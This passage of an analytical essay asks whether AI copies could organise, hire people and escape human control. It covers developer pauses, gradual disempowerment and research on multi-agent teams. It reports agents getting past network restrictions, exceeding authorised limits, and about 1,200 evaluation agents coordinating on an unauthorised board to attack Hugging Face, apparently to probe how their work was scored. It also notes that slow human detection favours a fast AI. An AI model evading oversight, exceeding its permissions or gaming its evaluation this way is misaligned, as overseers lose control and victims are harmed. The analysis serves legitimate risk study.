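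Better models may fix the forgetfulness and poor purchases, but they won't by themselves give an AI legal standing. Andon Labs is the legal employer of Luna's staff and guarantees their pay, and its founders signed the lease in San Francisco. ynet reports that in Sweden nearly every contract or dealing with the authorities requires an electronic identity that only a person can hold. These businesses therefore show that an AI can recruit and direct people when a company run by humans provides the legal standing.

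An AI needs less backing to get short errands done. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people to make deliveries, take photographs or attend events. People list their skills and rates, and the agents pay them in cryptocurrency, as Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* explains. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports that, by the site's own count, more than 776,000 people had signed up by July.

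Early results on RentAHuman were poor. Landes writes in *Rent-a-Human* that researchers could find only 83 visible profiles when the site claimed over 70,000 members, and that a $40 job to collect a parcel attracted 30 applicants but remained unfinished. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), the reporter earned nothing. The site has since moved on to larger trials, including a laundromat managed by AI, according to its page at the start-up investor Y Combinator.

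A $40 errand involving a parcel drew thirty applicants. This suggests that an AI with money could find someone willing to do most small, legal jobs, and that few people would ask what the parcel was for. According to JURIST, such AI agents usually work for a company or developer, so a person has normally approved the spending.

### Who could still stop it

Far fewer people control permission than supply labour. A power company can disconnect a data centre, though most data centres have generators that would run for a day or more. The data centre's owner can switch off the machines, and the developer can withdraw the model. A bank can freeze the money, and Andon Labs could end Luna's work in retail by cancelling one card. Governments can order any of them to act.

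In 2026, developers used this power on their own most advanced systems. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Anthropic reported that it had halted outside cyber-security evaluations and paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

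OpenAI announced a wider pause in September, covering training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. The Press Trust of India attributed the pause to an agent that had got past network restrictions during training, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests.

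These pauses show that developers could still withdraw permission in 2026, and that they would do so even at some disadvantage to themselves. The pauses are weaker evidence about a superintelligence that aimed to keep running, because nobody has reported that the paused systems tried to prevent them, and a developer can stop only the copies it controls. Once a company has published a model, or somebody has stolen it, anyone with enough computers can run it.

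People also have to notice that something is wrong. After the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face ended, OpenAI took about a week to find that its own agents had probably carried it out. A mind running at 10,000 times human speed could do more than 190 years' worth of thinking in that week. Speed superintelligence therefore gains most from slow institutions, at least while its plan is digital. It could finish moving money or files before a bank's fraud department opened. It couldn't build a power station in that time, so any plan that involved a lot of building would still need people to give permission or remain unaware.

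### Giving permission away

People may also give up control deliberately, one convenient step at a time. In Project Deal, an Anthropic experiment, AI agents bought and sold employees' belongings, and in one of the four versions the goods actually changed hands. The employees had agreed to take part, but once trading began, the agents made offers and closed deals without asking for their approval.

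In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same thing could happen to whole societies. Their scenario requires neither an openly hostile AI nor a sudden leap in ability. Companies, governments and cultural institutions have had to take some account of people because they needed them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI fills more and more of these roles, institutions can keep growing while paying less attention to what people want, and people have less and less power to change course.

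Permission can become impossible to withdraw in practice. Suppose a hospital starts using an AI to check its radiologists' work, and its managers can stop whenever they like. Ten years later the radiologists have retired and nobody has trained new ones. The managers still have the legal right to switch off the AI, but doing so would leave patients without diagnoses. A government might be in the same position with a power grid that only AIs knew how to balance.

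*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this scenario, and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose their influence. That assumption needs defending, because AI development depends on the economy and governments that would be changing. Mass unemployment could shrink the market that pays for new data centres. While their votes still counted, voters could also elect a government that refused to allow new data centres.

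An interruption in AI progress would help people only if it came early enough. A hospital that had replaced its radiologists with AI couldn't quickly go back to human ones, even if AI had stopped improving years before. But the possibility of an interruption is a strong objection to the claim that people would lose control of everything. AIs that stopped improving halfway would still need people for much of the physical work, and workers who can strike keep some influence.

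This slow route suits a collective superintelligence best. It requires a great many competent workers to fill a great many posts, but no single copy has to argue better than a debating champion or act faster than a bank. Because the route takes years, great speed would add little. The copies would need to be reliable and cheap, and people would have to keep finding it easier to renew the copies' contracts than to train a successor.

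## Whether many copies can organise themselves without human institutions

AI copies that took over a society's jobs one at a time would work within offices, markets and courts that people had already built. A collective superintelligence that stopped working with people would have to keep these institutions going, build its own or manage without any. If it could do none of these, Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of copies would be very clever but unorganised.

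### What institutions do

A builder orders bricks before his customer has paid because they have signed a contract. If the customer refuses to pay, a court decides who is right and can take the money from the customer's account. Money lets the brickmaker sell to the builder without needing anything built, and everyone can judge from the price how scarce bricks are. A site manager makes sure the roofers don't arrive before the walls are up. Norms cover small matters that nobody wrote down, such as not borrowing another man's tools.

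Human institutions discourage cheating among people with different aims, and they help people share information when nobody knows everything that matters to a job. Copies with one common goal would have no reason to cheat one another, but each would still see only part of the job.

| Institution | Problem it solves among people | What copies with a common goal would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Someone may gain by breaking a promise | A record of who will do what |
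| Courts | People dispute the facts and resist the verdict | A way to settle honest disagreements about facts |
| Money | People want something in return, and need to know what is scarce | A measure of scarcity, so that chips and power go where they are most useful |
| Management | People duplicate, delay or misunderstand one another's work | Nearly all of it |
| Shared norms | Strangers can't predict one another | Little at first, more if the copies drift apart |

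In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls a group of identical or nearly identical programs with a common goal a "copy clan". He expects it to avoid the friction in large human groups, whose members never all want quite the same thing. Imas and colleagues make a fuller case, attributing the limits on human organisations to people's finite attention, their private career interests, and the tacit knowledge lost when they hand work over in a summary. Copies of a model share the same weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. One copy can pass another its complete working notes, and neither has a career to advance.

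Exact transfer helps less than it seems to, because a copy has to read what it receives. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, illustrates this with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that can take in a million tokens (pieces of words) at once. If ten agents each produced 900,000 tokens of reasoning, none could take in all nine million at once, so they would have to exchange summaries, as people do. But a single agent that produced nine million tokens would also have to summarise its own earlier work. Ord therefore thinks large groups may do better relative to single agents on very long tasks than they do in existing data.

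### Goals that refer to "me"

Whether copies of an AI share a goal depends on what the goal refers to. If the goal is to keep a particular bridge standing, every copy has the same goal, and they can cooperate without a contract. But if each copy's goal is to keep itself running, "itself" refers to a different copy in each case, so even perfect copies become rivals as soon as only one computer is free.

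Loyalty to a user has the same effect. A million copies of an assistant may work for a million people, and two of them may end up bargaining with each other over a second-hand car. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classifies the failures of teams in which each agent has private information and answers to its own principal, the person it works for. These teams avoid a few failures of agents that share a workspace, such as losing the common record of a conversation, but they have others that can't arise without separate principals or private information. An act that is loyal to one principal can also be a failure for another, so these copies would need contracts as much as the people they work for do.

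Copies could also diverge as they gain experience. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* explains that today's agents learn little from their work, so developers store notes in text files and feed them back to the agent when they seem relevant. It also describes a possible agent that learns every day, perhaps through nightly changes to its weights. A million copies of such an agent, each with a different job, would no longer be identical after the first night. The collective could reset them all to the original, but would lose the tacit knowledge they had gained.

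In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that once AIs vary and compete, those best at spreading will take over, and that these will tend to be selfish. A small advantage would be enough. If one copy in a million had a change that made it spread 1 per cent faster than the others in each generation, its descendants would make up half the population after about 1,400 generations, or about two months if a generation lasted an hour.

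Hendrycks mainly worries that AIs will be selfish towards people. He accepts that evolution sometimes produces cooperation, as in ants, but doesn't expect it to do so in AI development. Copies are even more closely related than ants in a colony, so selection might favour AIs that help their own copies and neglect everyone else. A collective could prevent this by making every new copy from one protected original, but it would then need something like a constitution to determine who may change the original.

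### Shared mistakes

Suppose a copy gets one question in ten wrong. If three copies vote and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time. With eleven copies, it is wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes using this kind of redundancy and consensus to make AI systems reliable.

But identical copies tend to make the same mistakes. If each copy is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and half of those errors come from a blind spot they all share, the majority will be wrong at least 5 per cent of the time, however many copies vote. Imas and colleagues cite research in which varied groups of problem solvers outperformed groups of the most able individuals, who shared blind spots.

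Errors can also spread when agents talk. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that estimated probabilities together. In one case, they criticised one another's answers until the minority gave up a correct view. In another, they worked in sequence, and the later agents settled on a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) adds that accidents can come from interactions between parts that all work as designed, so testing each agent separately isn't enough.

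Human institutions catch mistakes partly because people differ. An auditor has a different employer from the accountant, and an appeal judge didn't hear the original case. Similarity makes it easier for copies to trust one another but harder for them to catch one another's mistakes. To catch more mistakes, a collective could include other models, or copies with different training, but it could then no longer assume that all its members had the same goals.

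### How AI teams fail

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) classified the failures in the records of teams built from large language models (LLMs). The teams ran on seven software frameworks, including AutoGen, ChatDev and CrewAI. Imas and colleagues put the failure rates at 41 to 87 per cent of tasks.

The researchers eventually labelled 1,642 records and found 14 kinds of failure. In an earlier set of just over 200, according to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), about 42 per cent of the failures came from the way the system and its tasks were specified, 37 per cent from agents working at cross purposes, and 21 per cent from poor checking of the results.

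A common goal wouldn't prevent many of these failures, because a loyal agent can still misread a vague instruction or declare a job finished too early. Cemri and colleagues conclude that better models won't be enough, because even a group of very able members can fail if it is badly organised. However, their paper first appeared in March 2025, and developers have since replaced the leading models of that time.

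### Nine models and six tests

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled comparison. They tested nine models alone and in four kinds of team, keeping the instructions, tools and total computing budget the same. In an independent team, the agents never talk, and the system simply puts their answers together. In a centralised team, one agent hands out the work and checks it. In a decentralised team, all the agents debate with one another. A hybrid team has a central agent but also allows some direct talk between members. Each team used one model, so its members were copies in the relevant sense.

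| Test | Work | Change in score compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Tasks for a junior financial analyst | +57% to +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information across websites | −35% to +9% |
| WorkBench | Common office tasks | −11% to +6% |
| Terminal-Bench | Running a computer by typed commands | −19% to +2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | −15% to −2% |
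| PlanCraft | Making objects in the game Minecraft | −70% to −39% |

(The ranges run from the worst kind of team to the best. The two software tests, Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, used only 20 tasks for each combination of model and team, so small differences there mean little.)

Financial analysis suited teams because several agents could read different documents at once, but the steps in PlanCraft have to be done in order. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put six blocks on a grid and pressed the button to craft it. A centralised team split the recipe, the inventory and the crafting among three agents, although the recipe took no time to find and everyone could already see the inventory. It then used much of its budget on messages.

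This part of the test put teams at a disadvantage because the members had to share one agent's budget. A superintelligence with plenty of chips could give every copy a full budget. That might remove the loss, but it wouldn't produce much gain on a sequential job.

Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tended to do harm once a single agent scored above about 45 per cent. The two extremes fit this rule, since single agents scored 35 per cent in finance, where teams helped, and 57 per cent on PlanCraft, where teams did harm. WorkBench is an exception, because single agents scored 63 per cent and decentralised teams still did slightly better. The formula behind the rule explains a little over a third of the variation in scores, although it correctly predicts the best arrangement for 87 per cent of the combinations that the researchers held back to test it.

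They also report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, and centralised teams only 4.4 times. Imas and colleagues repeat the higher figure, which is an estimate of the extra computing work caused by coordination failures, not a count of extra mistakes. Measured by failed tasks, the factor is only about 1.1 to 1.3.

All nine models are now out of date. They were GPT-5 and two smaller versions of it, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5. Anthropic withdrew Sonnet 3.7 in February 2026, before the researchers could use it in the software tests. Kim and colleagues say that newer models show the same relative preferences between kinds of team, but that doesn't show how teams would do if their members had learned to work together.

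### More agents or longer thought

Genewein and colleagues list large collectives of AIs as one of four possible routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. How capable such a collective could become depends on what each additional agent contributes.

In *Swarm Scaling* (2026), Ord compared adding agents with letting one agent reason for longer. Adding agents brought roughly half the gain, according to Imas and colleagues, who express his results as a rule for how output grows with the number of agents, n:

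output ∝ nᵞ, with γ between 0.48 and 0.68

Ten times as many agents would then produce 3 to 5 times as much, and a thousand times as many would produce 28 to 110 times as much. If the rule held for 300 million copies, they would do the work of 12,000 to 580,000 separate copies. Nobody has tested it at close to that scale. Imas and colleagues warn that the rule probably undervalues teams, because it leaves out the benefit of finishing sooner.

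Naam reaches a similar conclusion in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* He finds that more agents solve many problems faster but help much less with harder problems, where the gains shrink quickly and may stop. If he is right, a large collective of today's models would have some of the advantages of a speed superintelligence but few of those of a quality superintelligence.

The best-known example on the other side comes from mathematics. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that 10,000 agents had together solved a famous problem in a few days, according to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*. But in a podcast interview on 17 September, Noam Brown, the public face of OpenAI's work on groups of agents, attributed less than 10 per cent of recent breakthroughs to coordination, and most of the rest to single agents that can work on a problem for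 longer. This is an insider's estimate, not a measurement, but Brown would have more reason to exaggerate the value of coordination than to play it down, so the low figure is fairly credible.

The estimate also concerns a young technique. In June 2025, Brown compared AIs to cavemen because they worked alone and lacked anything like a civilisation. OpenAI has since begun to train some models alongside other agents, giving them tools to send messages and rewarding them for reaching objectives together. Brown says this training is very difficult, and that the agents easily end up working separately instead of dividing the job.

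In One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm*, a management researcher writes that he had expected people to have to design organisations for AI agents, much as they design companies. He now thinks he was wrong, because AIs can learn to organise work just as they learned to plan their own steps. His view conflicts less than it seems to with that of Cemri and colleagues, who doubted that a more capable model would automatically make a good team. A developer who trains models in teams is working on organisation directly.

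### Twelve hundred agents in July

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face grew out of a cyber-security evaluation at OpenAI. METR counted about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

The agents formed teams and divided the work without being asked, and Understanding AI reports that some made sacrifices for the group. Pathways AI describes many leaders. An agent came to lead mostly because it had found and shared something useful, or had been the first to propose the idea. Some agents also directed helpers of their own. Within days, the agents had a working form of management and perhaps the beginnings of shared norms.

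They also shared false beliefs about how the evaluation graded their work. METR thought the attack's main purpose was to find out how the scoring worked, not to steal the answers. The message board could spread a wrong guess as quickly as a real discovery, and hundreds of agents acted without anyone correcting the group. A human organisation can make the same mistake, but it usually includes a few people who get their information from other sources.

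Imas and colleagues cite the attack as a breakdown because the agents neglected their assigned tasks, and it was certainly a failure for OpenAI. It is also the best evidence so far that copies could organise themselves without instructions, which an AI would need to do if it wanted to act against its makers. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents, so the incident isn't evidence that this ability appears by itself. About 500 agents didn't join in, and the number alone doesn't show whether they refused, were busy or never heard of the plan.

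The evidence about lasting institutions is much weaker. A court or a currency is useful because it still works after its founders have gone and when its users dislike one another. OpenAI dates the attack to 11–13 July, which left the agents no time to create anything like that. They also came from one company and had related tasks from a single evaluation, so they never had to reconcile the interests of different owners. They didn't have to pay for their computers or decide which of them should shut down when power ran short.

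### Replacing, copying or staying inside

A collective of copies would probably stay inside human institutions at first, because people would own its computers and supply what it needs. It would deal with people using their money, contracts and, where it could, courts. It could do without these internally if the copies shared a goal that didn't refer to themselves.

A group of copies would still have to do some of what institutions do. It would need managers to divide the work, records that survive when a copy is deleted, and reviewers who don't share the workers' blind spots. The resulting organisation could look very different from a human firm. A single program might assign chips to jobs millions of times a second, and a new copy could start work already knowing the rules. Copies with conflicting goals could go on using human contracts and courts.

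To replace human institutions altogether, the collective would have to do all this for years, while its members learned different things and its equipment wore out. No experiment comes close to showing that a collective can do this. No known law prevents it, however, and the step from Brown's cavemen to the teams of July took only thirteen months.

Imas and colleagues suggest measuring how output grows as researchers add copies while giving each copy the same amount of computing power. The case for an independent collective would be much stronger if output grew at least in proportion to the number of copies, without a human manager, on work whose parts depend on one another.

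To learn more about institutions, researchers could have a group of copies run a complicated project for a year, and regularly replace members, give some of them conflicting interests and plant false reports. If the group kept settling its disputes and finding its mistakes without human help, its need for labour and supplies would be the main reason to expect it to stay inside human institutions. If it kept splitting up or acting on the false reports, a collective would need people to run it even if it had all the robots it wanted.
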